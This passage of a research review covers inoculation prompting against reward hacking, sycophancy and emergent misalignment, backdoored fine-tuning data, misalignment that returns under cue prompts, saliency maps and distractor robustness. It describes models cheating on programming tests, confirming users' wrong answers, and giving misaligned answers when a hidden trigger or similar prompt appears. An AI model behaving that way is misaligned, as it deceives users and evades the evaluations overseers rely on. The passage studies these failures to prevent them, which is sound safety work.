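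The correlation was weaker in other experiments, at 0.69 for harassment in replies to Reddit posts and 0.57 both for agreeing with users' mistakes and for cheating on programming tests with the model Mixtral. With the base version of Qwen 2, which had not been trained to follow instructions, none of the inoculation prompts produced cheating beforehand, so the rule could not rank them, even though some of them worked.

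Models that refuse harmful requests cause a similar problem. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that its prompts often failed to make the original models give bad medical advice or show broader misalignment, perhaps because the models refused. The researchers wrote ten rephrasings and chose one that asked the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor". This prompt produced more misalignment.

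### Reward hacking and sycophancy

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In one of Wichers and colleagues' programming examples, the task is to find a number's smallest prime divisor, and the visible test checks that the answer for 10 is 2. The training solution returns 2 for every number. The researchers trained the Qwen 2 base model entirely on such solutions, then tested the programs it wrote against the visible test and two hidden ones.

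Inoculation prompts that asked for code specific to the visible test reduced cheating and increased the number of correct programs compared with ordinary training. With two of the four prompts, the model wrote more correct programs than it had before training, even though every solution it trained on was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues think the model still learned Python syntax and how to follow the request.

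Another experiment concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Gemma 2B Instruct, a small Google model, was trained on greatest common divisor problems in which the user always proposed the right answer. Each training response praised the user, confirmed the answer and then worked through the problem. After ordinary training, the model often confirmed wrong answers too. Most inoculation prompts that told it to treat the user's answer as correct reduced this, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the same kind of problem.

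The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Prompts that asked for praise made the model praise users less but mostly failed to reduce its agreement with wrong answers. They had apparently protected the model against flattery, the behaviour named in them, but not against the false agreement that the researchers cared about.

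### How the instruction changes what the model learns

Wichers and colleagues express their explanation as a formula. Let *a* be how strongly the original model shows a trait when the prompt is neutral, *b* how strongly it shows the trait when the prompt contains the instruction, and *t* how strongly the training answers show it. After training with the instruction, the model's level under a neutral prompt should be

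*a* + *k*(*t* − *b*),

where *k* is the share of the change that carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it. The formula assumes that training continues until the model matches the training answers.

In the restaurant experiment, the trait could be the number of rating points that a mention of ambiance adds. Suppose the original model adds 0.1 points, the training answers show a difference of 2 points, and *k* is 0.9. Ordinary training would bring the model to 2 points. An instruction that makes the original model add 1.5 points would bring the result to 0.1 + 0.9 × (2 − 1.5) = 0.55. A weaker instruction that makes it add 0.5 points would bring the result to 1.45. An instruction that makes it add 2.2 points would bring the result to −0.08, so the trained model would rate reviews that mention ambiance slightly too low.

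The same formula applies to the trait the developer wants the model to learn. If the instruction also brings out that trait, *b* is high for it too, and the model learns less of it. Wichers and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 mini on responses with two traits. When the responses were playful and brief and the instruction asked for brevity, the model kept nearly all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. When the responses were empathetic and playful and the instruction asked for playfulness, the model also failed to learn empathy. Playful responses tend to be empathetic, so the instruction had brought out both traits.

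The researchers estimated *k* from 32 comparisons covering eight traits. The estimates were consistently close to 1, though somewhat lower for large changes. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the training responses, was trained on them and rated the results, so the estimates may not hold for other models or for traits that are harder to judge.

Tan and colleagues propose much the same mechanism, in which an instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, described earlier, involves a similar effect, in which a network stops learning the core feature because the shortcut has already made it confident. In the mechanism proposed for instructions, the model already expects the shortcut, so training does less to teach it the shortcut.

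Tan and colleagues' clearest example uses mathematics questions answered in Spanish and in all capitals. After ordinary fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English and still often used capitals. When they instead included an instruction about capitals, it answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals. The Spanish instruction also made GPT-4.1 use capitals less than ordinary training did, but it did not have this effect on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

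Tan and colleagues tested whether the instruction works through what the model already knows. They first taught the Qwen model two invented associations, so that it answered in capitals when the prompt said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it said "You are Bob". They then trained it on capitalized Spanish answers, with one of these sentences as the inoculation prompt. "You are Bob" reduced the learning of Spanish about as well as the explicit instruction did. "You are Alice" worked in the expected direction but much less well. Under a neutral prompt, the log-probability of Spanish answers without capitals levelled off at about −5, a probability of about 0.7%. The Bob result supports the proposed mechanism, but the Alice result shows that a learned association is not guaranteed to inoculate.

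### What the developer has to know

One objection is that somebody has to know about the shortcut before training, which Wichers and colleagues accept as a limitation. A person who hasn't noticed that the ambiance reviews all have high ratings can't write an instruction that mentions it, and the sycophancy experiment shows that describing the wrong behaviour may give the wrong protection.

Tan and colleagues' results suggest that a general description is sometimes enough. They studied emergent misalignment, the problem GRASP is also meant to prevent, in which a model trained on insecure code gives misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced misaligned answers after training on insecure code, on reward hacking and on odd artistic preferences, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still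 learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset.

The developer needed still less knowledge in a test with a backdoor (a hidden cue that triggers a behaviour). The training data contained 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a special marker in the user's message, and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. Tan and colleagues added an instruction describing the assistant as malicious only when the message contained an unusual token. This largely stopped the marker from triggering misaligned answers under neutral prompts, although the instruction did not identify the marker or the examples that contained it. Instructions that did not mention a trigger were much less effective, so the developer still had to suspect a backdoor.

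How well a general description works still depends on its wording. For the insecure code, prompts that mentioned "malice" almost completely prevented emergent misalignment, while prompts that only mentioned being "evil" were somewhat less effective. Few people would predict that difference, so a developer needs to test the trained model even if the instruction seems accurate.

### Behaviour that returns under similar prompts

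Wichers and colleagues' formula describes the model under a neutral prompt. Under the training prompt, their theory predicts that the trained model will show the unwanted trait at its full level *t*, because that is what it learned in training. A developer can therefore expect the behaviour to return if a user repeats the instruction. In the restaurant experiment, the inoculated model relied on the shortcut more than an ordinarily trained model did when the test prompt included an instruction to use it. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation increased compliance with requests for the unwanted behaviour.

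It is more troubling if other prompts also bring the behaviour back. Tan and colleagues found that a model inoculated against broadly misaligned answers could still give them after a short system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's message) about writing code. Their paper gives this prompt as "You write insecure code" in one place and "You write secure code" in another. Neither version asks for misaligned answers to general questions, and the second would normally sound reassuring.

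In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) systematically tested inoculation prompting on three kinds of training data, namely insecure code, answers in the persona of Hitler and obvious lies. It prevented misalignment under ordinary prompts in all three cases. But the inoculation prompt itself brought misalignment back, and so did some harmless prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. They call misalignment conditional if it appears only when the prompt contains cues that resemble the training data.

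Other treatments of the same problem share this weakness. When Dubiński and colleagues diluted insecure code with harmless conversations, the models passed the usual tests. They then added a system prompt telling the model to put its answer in a Python template. The table shows how often the answers to general questions were misaligned.

| Model | Insecure code in training data | Misaligned, ordinary prompt | Misaligned, Python template |
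|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Further training on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation did not remove the problem either. These results are stronger evidence against relying on tests that use only ordinary prompts than against inoculation prompting in particular. Dubiński and colleagues think all three treatments may still be worthwhile, because they often reduce misalignment even when the cues are present.

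A cue can bring back the behaviour without sharing words with the inoculation prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the fine-tuned model's internal activity just before it responded to different prompts. The prompts that most strongly brought back the behaviour tended to put the model in a state close to the one the training prompts produced. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The study covered two behaviours in two sizes of Qwen2.5 and did not show that the internal state caused the behaviour.

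### When the prompt separates training from use

The return of the behaviour suggests that inoculation prompting may work partly because the model learns to show all the traits in its training data only when the training prompt is present. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even a fixed, arbitrary training prompt can keep a trait from appearing under other prompts. They call this conditionalization, and it can suppress wanted traits as well as unwanted ones.

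In Wichers and colleagues' formula, a well-chosen instruction reduces *t* − *b*, while conditionalization reduces *k*. Either can make the unwanted behaviour rare under neutral prompts. If *k* were 0, the restaurant model would learn neither the shortcut nor anything useful about ratings. The gains in correct ratings and correct programs show that *k* was not 0 in those experiments, though the fixed wording could still have lowered it.

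Riché and Warncke used many rephrasings of the inoculation prompt so that the model could not tie its behaviour to one exact sentence. Both the wanted and the unwanted traits then carried over more strongly to ordinary prompts. Some earlier results may therefore have made inoculation look more selective than it was.

Adding the inoculation prompt to only some examples may work better. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* considers training data in which 95% of examples show both a wanted and an unwanted trait, and 5% show only the wanted one. When the same inoculation prompt accompanied every example, the unwanted trait leaked substantially into other prompts. The researchers then left the prompt off the clean examples and repeated those examples until they made up 25% of the training set. This reduced the leakage to about the level of a model trained only on clean examples,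 and the model retained more of the wanted trait. The results are averages over five combinations of models and traits.

The paper version, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), pairs the clean examples with four kinds of prompts: neutral ones, unrelated statements, direct negations of the inoculation prompt and other sentences that contradict its meaning. This trains the model to behave well under some of the prompts that might otherwise bring the bad behaviour back. The method requires somebody to identify clean examples, and the restaurant experiment had none because every training review fitted the shortcut.

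In *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, Gautam and Shah propose consistency training as a repair after inoculation. It teaches a model to answer the same way whether or not a prompt contains a particular cue. They report that the method requires few resources and effectively reduces the misalignment that the inoculation prompt and related cues can trigger. Developers must still guess which cues to include.

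### Inoculating with a new word

If ordinary words cause trouble because users' prompts contain similar ones, a developer could inoculate with an invented word instead. Such a word means nothing to the model at first, and irrelevant prompts inoculate poorly. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) therefore taught the model what the word meant before fine-tuning.

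The researchers added a new token to the vocabulary of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, a base model with 120 billion parameters, to name a "quarantine" mode. They trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that behave unsafely in this mode and normally everywhere else. They then fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations containing risky financial, medical and sports advice, with a system prompt that placed the model in quarantine mode. In some versions, the advice was also in German, capitals, verse or Shakespearean prose, so that the researchers could check whether a harmless trait carried over.

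The table gives misalignment rates when the quarantine token was absent. The comparison model was fine-tuned with the same prompts but had not been trained on the documents.

| Test | Without the documents | With the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Questions similar to the risky-advice training | 49% | 21% |
| Broader tests of misalignment | 41% | 17% |

The documents must have produced these reductions, not just the unusual prompt. The styles also carried over to ordinary prompts to some degree. But ordinary inoculation prompting did better than the new method on questions similar to the training data, did about as well on the broader tests, and preserved the styles better. The new method also gave unreliable results on models from the same family with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters.

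Misalignment also increased when test prompts resembled the fine-tuning prompts in meaning, even without the quarantine token. This is a serious setback for the idea, since the main reason for using an invented word was to keep ordinary prompts from triggering the behaviour. One possible explanation is that ordinary words in the fine-tuning prompts became cues too.

### Reinforcement learning

Wichers et al. and Tan et al. tested inoculation prompting only on fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training strengthens the ones that score well, so a prompt that asks for cheating could put more cheating into the training data. To avoid this, Wichers et al. suggest letting the model answer the ordinary prompt, then adding the inoculation prompt before using that answer to update the model.

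Some evidence suggests that related methods work. Tan and colleagues cite concurrent research by Azarbal and colleagues, who found that changing the prompts in this way could reduce exploitation of flawed scoring rules in reinforcement learning. O'Brien and colleagues report that their quarantine method could also reduce misalignment learned through reinforcement learning while preserving improvements in following instructions.

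According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in its production reinforcement learning, where automatic checks score the answers, as MacDiarmid and colleagues described in 2025. Such training probably uses answers that the model wrote itself, along with its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues imitated each of these conditions in supervised fine-tuning on the obvious lies. Using the model's own answers and including reasoning each tended to reduce conditional misalignment, but some remained in both cases. They did not run reinforcement learning itself, so it is uncertain how much would remain after production training.

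## Whether the content of the added context does the work

Added context can improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to its content. A longer prompt changes CLIP's text embeddings whatever the extra words mean. An inoculation prompt makes the training prompts different from later ones, and that difference alone can suppress a behaviour. ICRM changes the network and the training procedure as well as the information the model receives. To separate these causes, researchers run controls that keep the change but make its content wrong, random or missing. In two controls described earlier, shuffling the annotations removed UV-DRO's gain on the upside-down digits, but descriptions assigned to the wrong classes still produced some of the gain from language guidance on Skewed-CelebA.

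### Wrong and random descriptions in PerceptionCLIP

An and colleagues altered the ImageNet test images in 13 ways and compared several prompts for each. For an upside-down dog, the correct prompt added "upside-down" to "a photo of a dog", the wrong one added "upright", and the random one added characters such as "iaYo5n0Dli7". In another version, CLIP inferred the attribute itself. The average gains over the plain prompt were:

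| Added text | Average gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct attribute | 1.16 points |
| Attribute inferred by CLIP | 1.17 points |
| Random characters | 0.64 points |
| Wrong attribute | 0.57 points |

About half of the gain therefore did not depend on correct content. The other half was small but consistent, with the correct text doing better than the wrong text for all 13 alterations and better than random characters for all but brightening. The split varied widely between alterations. On snowy images, random characters lowered accuracy by 0.15 points, while the correct text raised it by 1.41. On upside-down images, the wrong text ("upright") raised accuracy by 1.02 points, and the correct text ("upside-down") raised it by 1.31.

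A false statement may help because of how the researchers built the prompts. For every prompt type except the plain one, they averaged the embeddings of three wordings, one of which was the plain prompt. Averaging several wordings often helps CLIP, as the 80 templates show. An and colleagues also suggest that random characters may act as useful noise, or give the network extra tokens to store information in. The difference between correct text and the controls, about 0.5 points, is therefore a better estimate of what the content contributes than the full 1.16 points. This estimate is still rough, because wrong words can also mislead CLIP and cancel some of the benefit of averaging.

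The content mattered less when the researchers altered each image in two ways at once. For images that were upside down with inverted colors, random characters produced a gain of 1.44 points and the correct text a gain of 1.88. For distorted grayscale images, the gains were 0.70 and 0.80, respectively.

They also tested the complete method with every attribute description replaced by a random string of the same length. For the satellite and pet photographs, the starting prompt already named the type of image.

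| Images | Starting prompt | Random strings | Real attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7% | 67.6% | 68.8% |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 74.0% | 75.5% | 78.4% |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 47.8% | 49.7% | 51.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.2% | 47.6% | 49.1% |
| Satellite photographs | 54.9% | 53.6% | 59.2% |
| Pets | 89.0% | 88.4% | 90.4% |

Random strings produced between a third and just over half of the gain on the four ImageNet collections. They lowered accuracy on the satellite photographs and pets, so the whole gain there must come from the words' meaning. These two are the specialized collections in the table, and their attributes, such as the source of a satellite image, were chosen to suit them.

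Descriptions of the class itself do worse in this kind of test. An earlier method used GPT to write features of each class for CLIP prompts, such as "a photo of a hen, which has two legs". *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) replaced those features with random words and characters and matched the method's accuracy. Adding a broad concept, such as "food" for a collection of dishes, could improve accuracy further, particularly when the class names were generic or ambiguous. This suggests that added words help when they clarify what a class name refers to, which "has two legs" does not do for "hen".

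All these controls measure average accuracy on datasets with no particular shortcut. They provide little evidence about whether descriptions help CLIP classify a waterbird in a forest because they are correct. For Waterbirds, An and colleagues ran the wrong and random controls on saliency maps, which are discussed separately below.

### Instructions about shoe size

The controls for inoculation prompting give much clearer evidence that the content matters. For the restaurant reviews, Wichers and colleagues replaced "ambiance" with "food" or "shoe size" in their sentence describing the shortcut, and both versions did much worse. The three sentences have the same form and almost the same length, so neither the extra words nor the difference between training and test prompts can explain the result.

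The programming experiment included a similarly close match. One inoculation prompt told the model that it was being judged on whether its code passed the visible test, even if the solution was not general. A control used nearly the same wording but made the criterion whether the code was written in Python 3. Other controls asked for lowercase letters, a standard code style, or no code in C#. All four controls did much worse than the instructions that encouraged cheating. "Answer in English" also worked poorly compared with the relevant instructions in the experiments on sycophancy and harassment.

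These results limit Riché and Warncke's objection. If any fixed training prompt can suppress a trait, an unrelated instruction should do so too, so the additional benefit of a relevant one must come from its content. However, the content could work either by making the cheating unsurprising or by making the cheating easier to associate with the training prompt, and either would make a relevant instruction more effective than one about C#.

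One result fits the first explanation poorly. Wichers and colleagues also used an example of a cheating solution as the inoculation prompt, without any instruction to cheat. This example didn't make the model Mixtral cheat before training, but it still worked well as an inoculation prompt. Its content mattered in that case, but apparently not because it elicited cheating before training.

### Other images from the same hospital

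ICRM changes so much at once that its experiments need several controls. To test the architecture, Gupta and colleagues trained the same transformer on each input alone. They also trained a version of ICRM on sequences that mixed examples from all the environments, so that the earlier inputs no longer came from the same writer or hospital as the current one. They then tested standard ICRM and this mixed version on new environments, with and without earlier inputs. The table gives average accuracy.

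| Dataset | Ordinary training | Same transformer, no context | ICRM, 0 inputs | ICRM, 100 inputs | Mixed training, 0 inputs | Mixed training, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 79.3% | 77.4% | 78.7% | 87.8% | 77.6% | 80.9% |
| Rotated MNIST | 94.2% | 94.3% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 88.9% | 92.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 31.8% | 29.7% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 38.4% | 39.3% |
| Camelyon17 | 68.6% | 50.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% | 92.9% | 90.7% |

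The FEMNIST results fit the theory. Given 100 characters from the same new writer, ICRM gained 9.1 points when trained on sequences by single writers, but only 3.3 when trained on sequences that mixed writers. The model had to train on single-writer sequences to learn how to use a new writer's characters. The mixed version also did worse on rotated digits, where it scored below even ordinary training.

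On Camelyon17, ICRM beat ordinary training even without other images from the new hospital. Adding 100 of them lowered its accuracy slightly, and mixing the hospitals in training made almost no difference, so information about the hospital can't explain the improvement. The transformer can't explain it either, because it did no better than guessing when trained without context. The remaining explanation is training on sequences. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this teaches the model to find relevant images among the earlier ones, and so extract better features from every image. If they are right, the gain is a side effect of the training procedure rather than an example of adapting to an environment.

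Explanation-based fine-tuning raises the same question. Ludan and colleagues compared models trained with and without explanations, so the targets differed in length as well as content. A model trained to produce a whole sentence gets most of its training signal from words other than the label, which might weaken the influence of a spurious cue regardless of the sentence's content. The relevant control gives each example either an explanation written for another example or irrelevant text. If the model remained just as robust, the longer target would be enough to explain the gain. If the gain disappeared, it would have depended on explanations that connect the evidence to the answer.

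### What a Grad-CAM map measures

Accuracy can't show which part of an image a model used, so researchers often add saliency maps as evidence. An and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017. Each layer of an image network produces many grids of numbers, called channels, in which each number describes one patch of the image. Grad-CAM takes one layer and one class. It gives each channel *k* a weight *α*ₖ, which is the average gradient of the class's score with respect to the numbers in that channel. The heat at patch (*i*, *j*) is then

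max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)),

where *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the channel's value at that patch. Patches with features that raise the score appear hot, and negative totals become zero.

An and colleagues quantified the maps by outlining each bird with Segment Anything, a tool that separates objects from their surroundings. They then compared the average heat on the bird with the average heat elsewhere and expressed the two as percentages. On the Waterbirds test set, the bird's share was 62.8% with the plain prompt, 66.3% when the prompt gave the correct background, 62.6% when it gave the wrong background, and 62.3% when it contained random characters.

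Unlike in the accuracy tests, only correct content helped here. This is fair evidence that the words "on water" change how CLIP matches an image of a lake, but the change is only 3.5 points. The test also supplied the true background, which PerceptionCLIP normally has to infer, and used ViT-B/32, the version of CLIP that had gained most from listing two backgrounds.

A more basic problem is that the formula replaces negative totals with zero. Suppose a photograph shows a waterbird in a forest. One channel responds to the bird with a value of 4 and has a weight of 0.5 for "waterbird", so the bird's heat is 2. Another responds to the trees with a value of 4 and has a weight of −0.75, because trees count against "waterbird". The total is −3, which the map shows as 0. All the heat is on the bird, even though the trees have more influence on the score. An and colleagues calculated their maps for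 the correct class, so on the images where the background misleads CLIP most, the maps may hide the background's influence.

### Maps that miss shortcuts and maps that invent them

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal shortcuts that the user does not already suspect. They tested four gradient-based saliency methods, but not Grad-CAM. In one task, models estimated bone age from hand X-rays. They added a hospital tag to the training images of prepubertal children, so that a model could recognize this class from the tag alone. In other versions, the shortcut was a striped pattern or a blurred background.

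They compared the maps using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. They regard scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for the hospital tag.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the tag, tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
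| Model that ignores the tag, tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The two models, untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when a model used it, but they also highlighted it, somewhat less, when the model ignored it. For dog breeds, though, the plain gradient maps of the model that ignored the tag resembled the tag more closely (0.76) than those of the model that relied on it (0.71). A highlighted region is therefore poor evidence that a model depends on it. All the methods had trouble with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. Maps for attributes such as lighting or image quality could have the same problem.

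The untagged images represent the case of a developer who does not know about the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would give no clear warning. The scores support this less directly than those in the other rows do, since three of the four are low and the two models' maps differed. But a developer usually has only one model, so cannot make that comparison, and a map of an untagged image cannot highlight a tag that isn't there.

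They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed model. Among people who were not told about possible shortcuts, no type of explanation led them to clearly reject a model that used one. With SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for a normal model. Even among people who had been warned, the median fell to 2 only with TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user specifies.

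*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and it proposes a way to compare every type of explanation on this task. Both conclusions can be true if explanations contain information that a statistical measure can detect but people tend to miss. Someone who has to approve a model would still need help using that information.

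Researchers have also looked for better maps. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses maps to train vision transformers, the type of network in three of the CLIP versions above. It produces them with AttnLRP, which traces the prediction backward through the network layer by layer. The paper describes purely gradient-based maps as technically limited for these networks, and AttnLRP's maps as more stable and more faithful to the model. That would make them a better training signal, but even a faithful map can't reveal a tag in an X-ray that has none.

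### Changing the feature and checking the answer

Adebayo and colleagues decided which of their models relied on a shortcut by editing images, not by using maps. They took untagged images that a model had not assigned to the pre-puberty class, added the tag, and measured the proportion that switched to that class. If 900 out of 1,000 switched, the score would be 0.90. They treated a model as relying on the shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every shortcut and class. Their verdict on the maps therefore depends on an intervention, a test that changes the feature and records what happens to the answer.

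For the same reason, Peng and colleagues' accuracy tests on Waterbirds, which has pasted backgrounds, are better evidence for PerceptionCLIP than its maps are. Interventions also have weaknesses, since someone has to suspect a feature before changing it, and the edit may alter something else. A tag is easy to paste onto an X-ray, but erasing a chest drain can leave marks that also affect the model.

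Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. Citing earlier criticism by Leavitt and Morcos, they argue that heatmaps often help people form intuitions without giving them a claim that a test could refute. "The model uses the bird" can be refuted only if it predicts what will happen when somebody changes the bird or the background.

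They also criticise interventions inside a network, where researchers strengthen or suppress a feature they believe they have identified. Changing one feature can affect several behaviours, the effect can differ between similar inputs, and several features can appear to cause the same behaviour. For example, a feature that seemed to control refusals in one chat model did not have the same effect when the input was ordinary web text.

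Their example of a translation model shows why the choice of test inputs matters here too. Suppose every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, and a neuron leads the model to choose the masculine form in Spanish. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest a biased translation, or to men, which would not. Switching it off would remove the masculine form in either case, so researchers would need sentences about women who are doctors or men who are not to tell which one it responds to.

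## When added context misleads the model

Adding material to a prompt gives a model more to misuse. In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the added context carefully, but an everyday prompt may include search results, old messages and hastily picked examples. Irrelevant material can mislead the model even when it is true. The model can also infer the wrong rule from a shortcut in the prompt's labeled examples. Neither problem requires the model to have learned a special cue in training, unlike the return of unwanted behavior under prompts that resemble an inoculation prompt.

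### One useless sentence

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added sentences to 100 school mathematics problems without changing the answers. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. She needs six bars, which cost $48. The researchers added a sentence about her neighbor, who buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. In one of its answers, the model wrote that Maria bought soap every 10 months and spent $960.

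OpenAI's Codex, given a prompt with one worked example, solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 versions with an added sentence. It solved every such version tested for only 6% of the original problems. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the problem's own topic and 80.7% when it was about something else, such as a person's shoe size.

The overall drop in accuracy may be somewhat exaggerated, because Shi and colleagues used only problems that at least one of their prompts had already solved, and any change of wording might cause some failures. But this would not explain why added sentences on the same topic as the problem did more harm than off-topic ones.

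In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) introduced a similar test, GSM-NoOp, which adds a clause that looks relevant to a math problem but isn't. Accuracy fell by up to 65%. They suspect that the models had trained on problems in which all the information was necessary. If so, this is a spurious correlation in the sense used here, because a number's presence in a textbook problem predicts that the solution will use it, but this no longer holds when someone adds an irrelevant number.

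Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. The drops in accuracy are weak evidence for that, since Shi and colleagues note that irrelevant information also makes children and some adults worse at solving problems.

### Math500-Noop

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, applied the same idea to Math500, a set of 500 harder problems. They had GPT-4.1-mini add one or two irrelevant numerical conditions to each. One problem defines a function *f*(*x*) and asks for *f*(−2) + *f*(−1) + *f*(0). The altered version also states that *a* = 7 and *b* = −5, although neither letter appears anywhere else. They measure the relative drop in accuracy:

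Δ% = [accuracy on Math500 − accuracy on Math500-Noop] / accuracy on Math500.

A 15-point drop is a relative drop of 25% for a model that starts at 60%, but 50% for one that starts at 30%.

For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning reduced the relative drop from 39% to about 17%. The training rewarded correct final answers to mathematics problems, and nobody marked which numbers were relevant.

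Fu and colleagues also trained the base version of this model in two ways on the same dataset. Distillation, in which a small model imitates the written solutions of a stronger one, gave higher accuracy on the original problems, while reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy on the altered ones. A developer who looked only at scores on the original problems would therefore have preferred the more distractible model. In another comparison, a version of a different distilled model that had also received reinforcement learning did better than the distilled model on both sets and had a smaller gap between them.

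They argue that the relative drop shrinks as a model's answers depend more on its written reasoning and less on hints in the prompt. The correlation between the two changes was −0.68, but it comes from at most eight checkpoints in two training runs and falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.065).

### Results for larger models

Larger models are also vulnerable, though to very different degrees. In *SMART* (2025), irrelevant information lowered the reasoning score of GPT-4.1 by 26.75% and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 8.37%. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% of their accuracy on school problems in Bangla when the problems contained two distractors. In *DAGGER* (2026), which also used problems in Bangla, models built for long reasoning lost 14 to 20 percentage points and used about five times as many tokens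 as standard models. The most harmful distractors gave quantities for a person or object related to the one in the question.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on 11 datasets. They added an unrelated document, an unrelated conversation or a "hard negative", which is a text that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table shows the accuracy of four of their seven models on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

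| Model | Nothing added | Unrelated document | Unrelated conversation | Look-alike text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0% | 86.7% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.0% | 69.8% | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 82.7% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 59.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b lost only one or two of the 30 mathematics problems, but the other two models could lose far more. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, look-alike text reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 84.0% to 33.0%, while an unrelated document reduced it only to 81.0%. A mathematics problem contains all the necessary facts, whereas these questions require the model to determine which documents to rely on.

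The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, compares harmonic means over the 11 datasets. Harmonic means give the lowest scores the most influence. For the model with the 80% drop, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, the ordinary average fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

Lee, Jo and colleagues also claim that random text is enough to make a model misaligned. They cite Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a test of social bias, which fell from 94.0% to 60.5%, but that drop came from look-alike text. With an unrelated document, the model still scored 90.0%. An unrelated conversation did reduce its score on a test of survival instinct, from 84.4% to 53.7%. All seven models date from 2025, so the stronger models released since may be less easily distracted.

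### Shortcuts in the prompt's examples

Suppose a prompt contains eight sentence pairs, each labeled as a contradiction or not. The four contradictions all contain "nobody" or "never", and the other four pairs contain neither word. The examples fit two rules, one about meaning and one about negation words. If the next premise is "The stage is empty" and the hypothesis is "Nobody is on the stage", the rule about negation words would wrongly mark the pair as a contradiction.

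The order of the examples can also create a shortcut. If the four contradictions come last, the rule "repeat the previous label" is right for six of the seven examples after the first. A model that follows this rule will label the next pair a contradiction, regardless of its content.

*In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem with small transformers trained from scratch. Each input contained up to 512 labeled Waterbirds images, followed by a new image to classify. In each class, 10% of the labeled images had the unusual background. The transformers received the images as embeddings from a pretrained network, and these embeddings represented birds better than backgrounds. The researchers therefore made a harder version, Waterbirds-severe, by adding a strong background signal to every embedding.

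With the simplest training, the transformer did not use the examples because it had memorized the task. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.0% with four examples and 84.8% with 512. To prevent memorization, the researchers shuffled the numbers in the embeddings, using a new order for each sequence. The transformer then had to work out the task from the examples, but it could also pick up the shortcut from them.

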